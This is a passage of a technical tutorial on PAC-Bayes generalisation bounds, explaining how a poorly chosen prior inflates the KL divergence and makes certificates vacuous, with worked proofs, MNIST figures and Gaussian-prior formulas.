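# How a badly chosen prior makes a PAC-Bayes bound vacuous

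## What a PAC-Bayes bound promises and where the KL divergence comes from

A PAC-Bayes bound is a result in statistical learning theory that limits the error a randomised predictor will make on new data, using only quantities that can be computed from data already in hand. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over predictors, called the prior and the posterior as in Bayesian statistics, though their roles are looser here. The bound adds a penalty to the training error, and the penalty grows as the posterior moves away from the prior. If the prior gives almost no probability to the predictors that training produces, the penalty can grow so large that the bound no longer rules out any error rate.

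A guarantee must include some penalty because a learner picks its predictor for its good score on the training data, and a good score is partly luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this with choosing an archer for a competition after each has taken one trial shot. If enough poor archers shoot, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye. The penalty must therefore grow with the number of candidate predictors, or with some substitute for that number when there are infinitely many.

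### The setting

Suppose a learner has m examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. A hypothesis h is a candidate predictor, such as a neural network with particular weights. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1; in classification, the loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from D, and the empirical risk r(h) is the average loss of h on the m examples. The learner can compute r(h) but not R(h), because D is unknown.

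PAC-Bayes theory works with distributions over hypotheses. A Gibbs predictor draws a new hypothesis from a distribution Q for each prediction, so its risk is the average of R(h) over Q. R(Q) denotes this average, and r(Q) denotes the corresponding average of the empirical risks. A bound on R(Q) limits the average risk over Q, but an individual hypothesis may have a higher risk.

The prior P is a distribution over hypotheses that someone fixes independently of the m examples. It need not express a belief. The posterior Q is any distribution the learner chooses after seeing the examples, whether or not it comes from Bayes' rule. For a neural network, Q is often a Gaussian centered on the trained weights. Because any sample can be unrepresentative, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, where δ is a small number such as 0.05.

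The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average under Q of ln(Q/P), in units called nats (the logarithm is natural). Take three hypotheses, with P giving them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose that the data favour the third, so that Q gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then

KL(Q‖P) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ −0.19 + 0 + 1.36 ≈ 1.17 nats.

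With a worse prior of 0.79, 0.2 and 0.01, KL(Q‖P) for the same Q is 2.77 nats, nearly all of it from the third hypothesis, which has a prior probability of only 0.01. With a prior of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the divergence is infinite because Q puts mass where P puts none. The order of the arguments also matters, since KL(P‖Q) is only 1.59 nats for the prior of 0.79, 0.2 and 0.01. PAC-Bayes bounds use KL(Q‖P), which is large when Q puts substantial mass where P puts very little.

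### From a list of hypotheses to a distribution over them

The use of a prior is easiest to see when the hypotheses form a list. For one hypothesis chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that R(h) exceeds r(h) by more than s to e^(−2ms²). The learner wants this for every h on the list at once, with total failure probability δ. So give each h its own share of the failure probability, δP(h), and solve for s:

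R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1−δ the inequality holds for every hypothesis on the list at once, including the one the learner chooses. The prior here only divides the failure probability δ among the hypotheses. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, starts from this inequality and interprets ln(1/P(h)) as the description length of h. The practical advice that follows is to give high prior probability to the hypotheses one expects to fit well.

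Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives an example with 100 classifiers, equal prior probabilities, 1,000 examples and a best empirical risk of 0.26. At δ = 0.05, the square-root term in the bound is 0.062, so the risk of the classifier with the lowest empirical risk is at most 0.322 with probability at least 95%. A numerical bound like this, for one trained predictor at one confidence level, is called a certificate.

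The list version fails for hypotheses with continuous parameters, because any smooth prior gives a single weight vector probability zero, and ln(1/0) is infinite. The bound can instead cover a region of weight space. If Q is the prior restricted to a set U of hypotheses and rescaled to have total probability one, then Q/P equals 1/P(U) everywhere in U and the divergence is ln(1/P(U)), which is finite as long as U has some prior mass. McAllester's earliest theorem for random selection covered exactly this case. Spreading Q over several hypotheses can help on a finite list too. With 1,024 hypotheses and a uniform prior, the divergence is ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats if Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis, and ln 2 ≈ 0.7 if Q is uniform over the better-fitting half. However, r(Q) then averages over hypotheses that fit less well than the best one.

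### The theorem and its constants

What McAllester wanted from the prior was a place to put knowledge about the problem, without the usual Bayesian risk of being wrong about it. The abstract of McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, describes an informative prior that encodes information about the expected setting, together with guarantees that hold in every setting with independent, identically distributed data. The first theorem for arbitrary posteriors on general hypothesis spaces came the same year, from McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*. As Alquier restates it, with its original constants, it holds with probability at least 1−δ over the sample, for all posteriors Q simultaneously:

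R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln m + 8) / (2m − 1) ).

In the 2003 paper McAllester replaced the terms (5/2) ln m + 8 by ln m + 2, with credit to Robert Schapire for the idea of bounding the squared gap between risk and empirical risk directly. The next improvement came from Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a note in circulation since 2004. Combined with a standard inequality, Maurer's theorem gives the form that most later work uses:

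R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

Better constants matter mainly when the divergence is already small. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, if Q equals P and the divergence is therefore zero, the square root is 0.041 with the 1999 constants, 0.027 with those of 2003 and 0.020 with Maurer's. If the divergence is 1,000 nats, all three formulas give between 0.224 and 0.228. For a learned predictor far from the prior, the constants barely matter, and the only term worth reducing is KL(Q‖P).

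### The proof, in four steps

The proof measures the gap between empirical and true risk by the divergence between two coin flips with those biases,

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)),

with p the empirical and q the true risk. The lower-case kl compares two numbers between 0 and 1. The upper-case KL compares two distributions over hypotheses.

The first step changes the measure from Q to P. For any function φ of the hypothesis, writing E_Q and E_P for averages under Q and P,

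E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ].

This is the inequality half of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, named after Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. A short derivation, like the one in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), uses only the concavity of the logarithm. The average of e^φ under P can be rewritten as an average of e^φ · P/Q under Q. This can only drop hypotheses to which Q gives no mass, so E_P[e^φ] ≥ E_Q[e^(φ − ln(Q/P))]. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln E_P[e^φ] ≥ E_Q[φ] − KL(Q‖P). Rearranging gives E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ].

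KL(Q‖P) enters the proof only at this step. Averages under Q are hard to handle because Q depends on the data through a training algorithm that nobody can analyse. The step replaces them with averages under P, which are easy to handle, and adds KL(Q‖P) to the bound. No smaller term would work in general, because if φ = ln(Q/P), then E_P[e^φ] equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and both sides of the inequality equal KL(Q‖P).

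For the bound, set φ(h) = m · kl(r(h)‖R(h)). Then

m · E_Q[kl(r(h)‖R(h))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^(m·kl(r(h)‖R(h)))].

The last term no longer contains Q. It is still random, since r(h) depends on the sample, and the second step limits its size on average. For a fixed hypothesis with a loss of 0 or 1, the chance of exactly k mistakes in m examples is the binomial coefficient times R^k (1−R)^(m−k), where R is short for R(h). The exponential, evaluated at k mistakes, is (k/(mR))^k · ((m−k)/(m(1−R)))^(m−k). The unknown R cancels in their product, so the expectation is a sum over k that depends only on m. Maurer shows with Stirling's formula that this sum is at most 2√m for m ≥ 8. Losses strictly between 0 and 1 can only make the expectation smaller, by a convexity argument. The sum is also at least √m for m ≥ 2, so a proof along these lines cannot remove the logarithm of m entirely.

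So for each fixed h the average over samples of e^(m·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) is at most 2√m, whatever D may be. Averaging over hypotheses drawn from P preserves the limit. The proof then exchanges the two averages, so that the one over samples stands outside:

E_S[ E_P[e^(m·kl(r(h)‖R(h)))] ] ≤ 2√m,

where E_S is the average over samples. This exchange is the place where P has to be independent of the sample, and Seldin justifies it in just those words in the textbook's proof. If P shifted with the sample there would be no fixed order of averaging to reverse.

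A deliberately illegitimate prior makes the requirement concrete. Let the labels be fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs, and let no input ever repeat. For each sample S there is a hypothesis that memorises the m labels and guesses everywhere else; its empirical risk is 0 and its risk is 1/2. Someone who looks at S first and then puts the whole "prior" on that hypothesis, with Q equal to it, gets KL(Q‖P) = 0. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the formula would then certify a risk of at most 0.020 for a predictor that is wrong half the time, and it would do so on every sample. In the proof, the quantity that ought to average at most 2√m = 200 equals e^(m ln 2), which is 2 to the power 10,000. (Priors that draw on data legitimately do exist. They leave the examples that shaped them out of the bound, or else add a correction.)

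The third step uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random variable exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ. Here the variable is E_P[e^(m·kl(r(h)‖R(h)))], whose mean over samples is at most 2√m. So with probability at least 1−δ over samples, its logarithm is at most ln(2√m/δ).

Because that quantity does not involve Q, a single application of Markov's inequality covers every posterior simultaneously, including those the learner finds by minimising the bound itself. The list version had to give each hypothesis its own share of δ, whereas here one event covers uncountably many distributions, and the KL(Q‖P) term already accounts for choosing among them. According to Maurer, Markov's inequality is also the loosest step in the proof.

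The fourth step tidies up the left-hand side. Since kl is convex in its two arguments together, Jensen's inequality puts kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) below the average of kl(r(h)‖R(h)) under Q. Combining everything so far,

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

This is the kl form of the bound. Pinsker's inequality, 2(p−q)² ≤ kl(p‖q), converts it into the square-root form, which is looser and loses some sharpness when the empirical risk is near zero. Maurer improved the logarithmic term from ln(2m) to ln(2√m) and replaced m−1 with m. These changes lower the bound modestly, but the gain is larger when measured in confidence. At m = 10,000, a bound that earlier versions gave with failure probability 1/100 now holds at the same value with failure probability below 1/10,000.

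*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) proves the bound by the same sequence of inequalities, but measures the gap with a general convex function instead of kl. A different function changes the logarithmic term and the way one solves for R(Q). The KL(Q‖P) term stays the same because every version uses the same change of measure, so choosing a different function cannot repair a bad prior.

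### An empty bound is still a true one

For every data distribution D and every prior P that is independent of the sample, with probability at least 1−δ, the inequality holds for all Q. The proof does not assume that P resembles the truth, that good hypotheses have high prior probability, or even that P is a sensible choice. McAllester describes the guarantee as "independent of any truth of the prior". In ordinary Bayesian inference, by contrast, a posterior probability is only as trustworthy as the prior and the model behind it.

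The quality of the prior affects only the size of the bound's right-hand side. Suppose a learner has m = 1,000 examples and settles on a single hypothesis h with empirical risk 0.05. At δ = 0.05, a prior fixed in advance with P(h) = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.127, while one with P(h) = e^(−5,000) gives a bound of 1.63. Both bounds are valid, but the second is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

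A bound at or above 1, the largest possible loss, is vacuous. If the divergence is infinite, so is the bound, and it holds trivially. An ill-chosen but legitimate prior can therefore make the bound useless, but it cannot raise the probability that the bound fails above δ. The illegitimate prior of the memorising hypothesis instead produced a small bound that was wrong. A suspiciously good value is therefore more worrying than a vacuous one, and the first thing to check in a certificate is whether the prior was really independent of the examples in the bound.

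A vacuous bound is not evidence that the predictor is bad. A bound of 1.63, for example, is compatible with a risk of 0.01 or 0.9.

Alquier gives an example in which a uniform prior makes the bound vacuous. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units, inputs of 100 × 100 pixels, and weights that are all either −1 or +1, so there are 2^1,000,100 possible networks. If they all have equal prior probability and one of them classifies all of 10,000 training images correctly, its penalty ln(1/P(h)) is 1,000,100 × ln 2, about 693,000 nats, and the bound is about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetical slip, but the conclusion is the same.) With a million images the formula gives 0.59. That is below 1, so the bound is no longer strictly vacuous, but it is called uninformative because it is above 0.5, the error of random guessing on a two-class problem. The uniform prior gives a network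 that separates the images the same probability as one with scrambled weights, and there are so many of the latter that this probability is tiny.

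## How large the divergence must be to empty the bound

Alquier's binary network has a divergence of about 693,000 nats, which is hopeless with 10,000 training images and nearly tolerable with a million. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the divergence per training example. To find the limit, write K for KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ), so that the McAllester-style bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(K/(2m)).

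The right-hand side reaches 1 when K = 2m(1 − r(Q))². With m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic part of K is 9.2 nats, which is negligible when the divergence is large, so the bound becomes vacuous once KL(Q‖P) reaches about 2m(1 − r(Q))².

MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits on which researchers have tried out many PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks, has 60,000 training images. If the learned predictor makes no training errors, the bound passes 1/2 at a divergence of about 30,000 nats and becomes vacuous, reaching 1, at about 120,000. Training errors lower this threshold to about 97,000 nats at an empirical risk of 0.1 and about 59,000 at 0.3.

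A network with a million weights reaches a divergence of 120,000 nats when each weight contributes only 0.12 nats, which is the divergence between a coin that lands heads 74% of the time and a fair one. A prior that is slightly wrong about every weight can therefore loosen the bound as much as one that is very wrong about a few.

The threshold is proportional to m, so enough data would make any bound non-vacuous if its divergence stayed the same. But the divergence usually grows with m, because more examples let a learner tell good hypotheses from nearly good ones, and Q then narrows and moves further from P. Maurer treats a divergence that grows faster than the logarithm of m as the generic case in machine learning.

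### What the kl form changes

The square-root form is a loosened version of the kl form, so the threshold might be an artefact of the loosening. To read a bound off the kl form, find the largest R(Q) for which kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most K/m. At zero training error this is easy, since kl(0‖R) = −ln(1 − R), and the bound is

R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−K/m).

The table compares the two forms at zero training error and at a training error of 0.1. It leaves out the logarithmic term.

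| KL/m | KL in nats at m = 60,000 | Square-root form, r = 0 | kl form, r = 0 | Square-root form, r = 0.1 | kl form, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 6,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 30,000 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 60,000 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 120,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

In the top row, the kl form gives a bound seven times smaller at zero training error. For small K/m and no training errors, its penalty is roughly K/m instead of √(K/(2m)). The advantage shrinks as the divergence grows and is already modest at a training error of 0.1.

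The kl form gives a bound below 1 at any finite divergence, because kl(r‖R) grows without limit as R approaches 1. For a two-class problem, however, a certificate of 0.86 is worse than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. At zero training error, the kl form passes 0.5 when the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per example, or about 41,600 nats for 60,000 examples.

That figure of ln 2 nats is one bit, which is also the information a two-class label carries. If the labels are coin flips, any hypothesis fixed in advance matches all m of them with probability 2^(−m), so on average the hypotheses that match them have a total prior probability of 2^(−m), whatever the prior. If a learner memorises the labels, its posterior therefore has a KL divergence of about m ln 2 nats or more from the prior. The bound is then about 1/2 or higher, as it must be, because nobody can predict the next flip.

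### Why a sharper inequality does not help

The general proof also works with other convex functions in place of kl, and a cleverly chosen one might do better. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* contains a proof that none can do much better. Suppose someone could choose the convex function after seeing the empirical risk and the divergence, which is not legitimate. Even then the bound on R(Q) could not fall below the solution of

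kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Any gain on the left of the inequality comes with at least as large a loss on the right. For each convex function there is a constant A such that the function never exceeds kl by more than A, while the logarithmic term, after division by m, is at least A. Foong, Bruinsma and their co-authors also searched numerically, with m = 30, by training a small neural network restricted to convex functions. Its bound approached the theoretical limit from above.

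The limit differs from the ordinary kl form only by ln(2√m), which is 6.2 nats at m = 60,000. A better convex function can therefore improve the bound by no more than lowering the divergence by 6.2 nats would. If the divergence is 60,000 nats, the bound at zero training error is 0.63 with or without this gain. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) extends this kind of optimality result, up to a lower-order term, beyond bounded losses by replacing kl with a function suited to the loss distribution.

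Some bounds shrink or remove the logarithm of m, but they multiply KL(Q‖P) by a constant larger than 1. Maurer points out that this is a disadvantage whenever the divergence grows faster than ln m. It makes the bound worse for a predictor far from the prior.

A more radical option is to replace the KL divergence, as *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) does with a change of measure from the analysis of betting algorithms. Up to constants and logarithms, the new penalty is √(KL(Q‖P) · TV(Q,P)/m). TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same set of hypotheses. Since TV is at most 1, the new penalty is never of a larger order than the old one, and it can be far smaller.

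Suppose Q draws from the prior with probability 0.99 and otherwise returns one particular hypothesis, whose prior probability is e^(−10,000). The KL divergence is about 100 nats, but the total variation (TV) distance is 0.01, so their product is about 1. Replacing the KL divergence with this product cuts the penalty about tenfold, apart from constants and logarithms, but the predictor is almost entirely untrained. If a trained network's Q is concentrated on a set of hypotheses with tiny prior probability, TV is almost exactly 1 and the product is almost equal to the KL divergence. For a Q on a single hypothesis of very small prior probability, the new bound's leading term is about 2√(KL/m), against 0.71√(KL/m) in the McAllester-style bound. The KL divergence is not the only possible measure of distance from the prior, but this replacement does not repair a prior that misses the learned predictors.

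### Why some bounds have KL/√m

Some PAC-Bayes bounds have a penalty that grows as KL/√m instead of √(KL/m), and a reader who takes them at face value will conclude that a much smaller divergence makes a bound vacuous. With m = 60,000 again, KL/√m reaches 1 at 245 nats, while the McAllester-style penalty reaches 1 at 120,000 nats.

The difference comes from a parameter. Alquier begins with a linear bound due to Olivier Catoni, which holds with probability at least 1−δ for all Q simultaneously:

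R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8m) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The proof uses the same change of measure as before, with λ(R(h) − r(h)) in place of m · kl(r(h)‖R(h)). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of e^(λ(R(h) − r(h))) over samples is at most e^(λ²/(8m)), and dividing by λ gives the two terms of the penalty. The value of λ > 0 must be chosen before seeing the data, because the bound from Markov's inequality holds for every Q at once but only for one λ.

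With λ = √m the penalty is 1/(8√m) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/√m, which is where KL/√m comes from. This choice suits a divergence of about a nat or less. For a larger one λ should be larger. The best value is √(8m(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), and if one substitutes it the penalty becomes

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

the familiar square root. With m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 1,000 nats, the linear bound has a penalty of about 10 at λ = √m = 100 and about 0.22 at the best λ, which is near 9,000.

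The best λ depends on Q and therefore on the data, so using it directly would generally break the guarantee. The exception is a single hypothesis under a uniform prior on a finite list, where the divergence is the same whichever hypothesis the learner picks, so the best λ is known beforehand. Alquier prints this λ with the logarithm in the denominator under the root, but it belongs in the numerator. In other cases, one can fix a grid of values and apply the bound to all of them at once, dividing δ equally among them. For m = 60,000 the thirteen values 1, e, e², …, e¹² are enough. Dividing δ adds ln 13 ≈ 2.6 nats to the divergence, and the grid point nearest the best λ keeps the penalty within 13% of its minimum over the range that matters.

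A bound with KL/√m is tuned for a small divergence, so its difference from a bound with √(KL/m) does not reflect a different view of how much a bad prior hurts. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where this tuning is sensible. Its general theorem bounds a function F of the true risk R and empirical risk r in terms of the divergence. Choosing F = 2m(R − r)² leads to a McAllester-style bound, while F = √m(R − r) leads to one with KL/√m. The paper uses the second choice with a prior that depends on the sample and already favours hypotheses with low empirical risk, so a learner can keep Q close to the prior. In return, the bound has no logarithm of m.

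### What a uniform prior costs

Under a uniform prior over M hypotheses, a posterior concentrated on any single hypothesis has a divergence of ln M nats. At zero training error, the McAllester-style bound becomes vacuous when ln M reaches about 2m, or when M is about e^(2m). A large M can be harmless, since ln M is only 13.8 nats for a million hypotheses. But the number of possible settings of a neural network grows exponentially with its number of weights, so ln M grows in proportion to the number of weights.

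In Alquier's network, each of the 1,000,100 binary weights adds ln 2 nats to the divergence. With 10,000 images that makes 69 nats per example, about 35 times the threshold. The square-root bound falls below 1 at about 347,000 images, below 1/2 at about 1.39 million, and to 0.1 only at about 35 million. With a million images, the square-root form gives 0.59 and the kl form gives 0.50, because there is about one bit of divergence per label. Under a uniform prior on binary weights, a network that fits its training set perfectly gets a bound better than guessing only if it has fewer weights than examples. Ordinary networks store each weight in 16 or 32 bits, so a uniform prior over all the stored values makes the divergence 16 or 32 times larger.

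If Q is uniform over k of the M hypotheses, the divergence is ln(M/k), so spreading Q over several networks reduces it, but here not by much. Exchanging two hidden units together with their weights does not change what the network computes, so a network with 100 distinct hidden units has 100! equivalent copies. Making Q uniform over all of them lowers the divergence by only ln(100!) ≈ 364 nats out of 693,000. A large reduction would require a sizeable fraction of all possible networks to classify the images well.

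The same arithmetic applies to learning a prompt, the instruction that a user gives a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) concerns choosing a prompt automatically using a small set of labelled examples. With a vocabulary of V words or word fragments there are V^L prompts of length L, so under a uniform prior the divergence for a single chosen prompt is L ln V nats. For V = 50,000 and L = 20 that is 216 nats. This is far smaller than the divergence for a network's weights, but the data sets are also tiny. With 100 examples the penalty is 1.05 at δ = 0.05, so the bound is vacuous even for a prompt that makes no mistakes. With 1,000 examples the penalty is 0.33.

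An infinite list of hypotheses has no uniform prior, but it doesn't need one. When Q is concentrated on a single hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) uses this fact to extend results on discrete priors to PAC-Bayes learning. The prior in its construction gives the hypothesis at position i a probability of 1/(i log² i + 10). The divergence for the millionth hypothesis is then about 20 nats, little more than the 13.8 it would be under a uniform prior on the first million. The drawback is that the divergence depends on the order of the list. If training tends to produce hypotheses around position e^(100,000), the divergence is about 100,000 nats.

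### How much probability the good predictors need

All these examples have the same structure, and the KL divergence itself yields a general condition. Let G be a set of hypotheses, for instance all networks with a training error below 2%. Someone who is told only whether the drawn hypothesis lies in G has less information for telling Q from P than someone who is told the hypothesis itself. So the divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions cannot exceed the divergence between Q and P. This is the data-processing inequality:

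KL(Q‖P) ≥ kl(Q(G)‖P(G)).

If Q puts all its mass on G, then Q(G) = 1 and the right-hand side is ln(1/P(G)). Restricting the prior to G and renormalizing it gives a posterior with exactly this divergence, so ln(1/P(G)) is the smallest divergence any posterior can have if it puts all its mass on the good predictors.

A penalty of 0.1 at m = 60,000 therefore requires P(G) to be at least about e^(−1,200), or about 10^(−521), since √(1,200/120,000) = 0.1. The next table gives the largest divergence allowed for several targets, and hence the exponent of the smallest prior probability. It again omits the logarithmic term, which would lower each divergence by about 9 nats.

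| Penalty at m = 60,000 | Largest KL, square-root form | Largest KL, kl form at zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30,000 | 41,600 |
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 3,100 |
| 0.02 | 48 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 600 |

A prior is badly chosen for a given target when it gives the good predictors less probability than this. The required probability depends on the target and on m. With 1,000 examples instead of 60,000, a penalty of 0.1 in the square-root form allows a divergence of about 13 nats after subtracting the logarithmic term, so the good predictors need a prior probability of roughly three in a million.

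In a space with many dimensions, a prior can easily put a probability of less than e^(−1,200) on the weights that classify well. For example, a network with a million weights might classify well as long as every weight stays within its own range. If the prior draws the weights independently, it has to give each weight an average probability of 0.9988 of landing in its range to put e^(−1,200) on the set where all of them do. If the probability is 0.99, the divergence is about 10,000 nats and the penalty is 0.29. If it is 0.9, the divergence is about 105,000 nats and the penalty is 0.94, which makes the bound nearly vacuous.

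The condition also holds, in a weaker form, when Q puts only part of its mass on good predictors. If the empirical risk of Q is r, then at least half of Q's mass lies on hypotheses with empirical risk at most 2r, because otherwise the average would exceed r. By the data-processing inequality, these hypotheses together have prior probability at least e^(−2·KL(Q‖P))/4.

### The exact condition for the linear bound

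In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a theorem. If the learner may choose any Q, the lowest bound that a given prior permits depends only on the distribution of the empirical risk over hypotheses drawn from that prior.

For any Q, the proof redistributes Q's mass in proportion to the prior within each group of hypotheses that have the same empirical risk. This leaves the average empirical risk r(Q) unchanged and, by convexity, does not increase the divergence, so the bound gets no worse. The density of Q relative to the prior then depends on a hypothesis only through its empirical risk. The theorem covers the linear bound, McAllester's 2003 bound and Maurer's kl form, but not bounds that also use the variance of the losses.

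For the linear bound the best Q has an explicit formula, the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by e^(−λr(h)) and rescales. Substituting it gives the lowest possible value of the bound,

−(1/λ) ln E_P[e^(−λr(h))] + λ/(8m) + ln(1/δ)/λ.

The average under P in the first term is large if the prior gives appreciable mass to hypotheses with low empirical risk, and the rest of the prior hardly affects it. An example from the paper has 500 examples, δ = 0.05 and two predictors, one that makes no errors on the sample and one that is wrong half the time. The prior gives each probability 1/2, so the average empirical risk under the prior is 0.25. With λ = 100 the bound is only 0.062, because moving all the mass to the predictor with no errors gives a divergence of only ln 2 nats. If the prior instead puts everything on a single predictor with an empirical risk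 of 0.1, the bound is 0.155, although the average risk under the prior is much lower. A prior can therefore put half its mass, or nearly all of it, on useless predictors without loosening the bound much, as long as it leaves enough for the good ones.

How much is enough? Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that a certificate of G from the linear bound requires the prior to put at least

α · e^(−2G²m)/δ

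on hypotheses with an empirical risk of at most G/(1−α), for every α between 0 and 1. The exponent 2G²m is the same as in the table above. The factor 1/δ comes from the confidence term, which uses up part of the allowance, and α covers posteriors that mix good and bad hypotheses. If G is below √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), the linear bound cannot reach it with any prior.

In the worked case, a certificate of 1.5% on 60,000 examples with δ = 0.035, the prior must give a probability of at least about 5 × 10^(−12) to predictors with a training error below about 1.7%. A numerical calculation suggests a stricter condition of about 5 × 10^(−11) on predictors with less than 1% error.

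Estimates of the same probability for some hypothetical priors on MNIST show that this is demanding. If the predictions are independent random guesses among the ten digits, the chance of so low an error is below 10^(−50,000). If the prior already separates the ten digits perfectly and only the class labels are random, the chance is 2.8 × 10^(−7), which is large enough. If there are instead twenty perfect clusters with random labels, the chance is about 2 × 10^(−20), which is too small.

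The last case, the twenty-cluster prior, shows how much these numbers depend on the choice of bound. It needs about 45 nats, for which the linear bound with the best λ gives a certificate of 2.0% and misses the 1.5% target. But a correctly labelled clustering makes no training errors in this example, and the kl form gives about 0.1% for the same 45 nats. The linear bound is very loose for accurate predictors because it rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows an error rate near zero to fluctuate as much as one near 1/2. With the kl form, a prior probability of about 10^(−21) on predictors with 1% training error is enough for a certificate of 1.5%, if Q is concentrated entirely on them. For predictors with no training errors, about 10^(−390) is enough.

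Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would lead to looser conditions, and that their condition is necessary but not shown to be sufficient. Their figure of 10^(−11) therefore does not establish how much probability a PAC-Bayes prior needs on MNIST. Their theorem about the distribution of the empirical risk is more durable because it also covers the kl form.

If, under some prior, the empirical risk has the same distribution on a data set with real labels as on one with coin-flip labels, then the best bounds on the two data sets are identical. A valid bound for coin-flip labels can hardly ever be below 1/2, so the bound for the real labels is not useful either. A prior that leads to a good bound must therefore already favour predictors that do well on the real labels, before anyone has seen the sample. This is a substantive demand, although PAC-Bayes theory usually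 presents the prior as only a reference distribution. For deep networks, Rivasplata and colleagues call choosing a prior without data "a wild guess" about what the posterior will look like.

Experimenters were surprised to find that the KL divergence did not increase when they used larger networks with priors trained on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues offer an explanation. For the best Q, the divergence between two distributions over millions of weights equals the divergence between two distributions over a single number, the empirical risk, and the number of weights does not appear in it. If the larger network's prior already produces lower errors, less probability mass has to move and the divergence can fall. With a prior that ignores the data, extra weights increase the divergence when they make good predictors rarer, as they do under a uniform prior on binary weights.

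In practice a learner cannot compute the best Q for a large network, so it searches a restricted family, usually Gaussian distributions over the weights. The divergence then depends on where the prior lies in weight space as well as on how much probability the prior gives to good predictors.

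## Gaussian priors on network weights: wrong centre, wrong width, wrong coordinates

Researchers who compute PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks usually make both the prior and the posterior Gaussian, because the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. Suppose a network has d weights. The posterior Q draws each weight from a normal distribution around its trained value, with standard deviation σ_Q. The prior P draws each weight around a value that someone fixed beforehand, with standard deviation σ_P. These standard deviations are the widths of the two distributions. If Δ is the vector from the prior's centre to the posterior's, and ‖Δ‖ is its length, then

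KL(Q‖P) = ‖Δ‖²/(2σ_P²) + (d/2) · ( σ_Q²/σ_P² − 1 + ln(σ_P²/σ_Q²) ).

Both distributions treat the weights as independent, so the divergence is a sum over single weights. For one weight, ln(Q/P) equals ln(σ_P/σ_Q), plus the squared deviation from the prior's centre divided by 2σ_P², minus the squared deviation from the posterior's centre divided by 2σ_Q². Under Q, the squared deviation from the posterior's centre averages σ_Q², and the squared deviation from the prior's centre averages σ_Q² plus the squared distance between the two centres. Substituting these averages and summing over the d weights gives the formula.

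The ‖Δ‖² part is the distance term, which is zero when the centres coincide. The rest is the width term, which is zero when the widths are equal. The number of weights appears only in the width term, so if the widths match, the penalty is no larger for a large network than for a small one at the same distance.

A prior that is too narrow increases the KL divergence far more than one that is too wide by the same factor. The width term is 1.8 nats per weight if σ_P is ten times σ_Q, but 47 nats if σ_P is a tenth of σ_Q. Even so, with 100,000 weights and 60,000 examples, a prior that is 12% too wide adds about 1,200 nats, which alone produces a penalty of 0.1.

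### The best width for a given centre

Suppose a hypothetical network has d = 100,000 weights, m = 60,000 training examples, and prior and posterior widths both equal to 0.05. If the prior's centre is at a distance of 30 from the trained weights, a typical weight is about 0.095 from its prior value, or roughly two widths. The width term is zero and the distance term is 900/0.005 = 180,000 nats. The penalty is 1.22, so the bound is vacuous even if the network makes no training errors.

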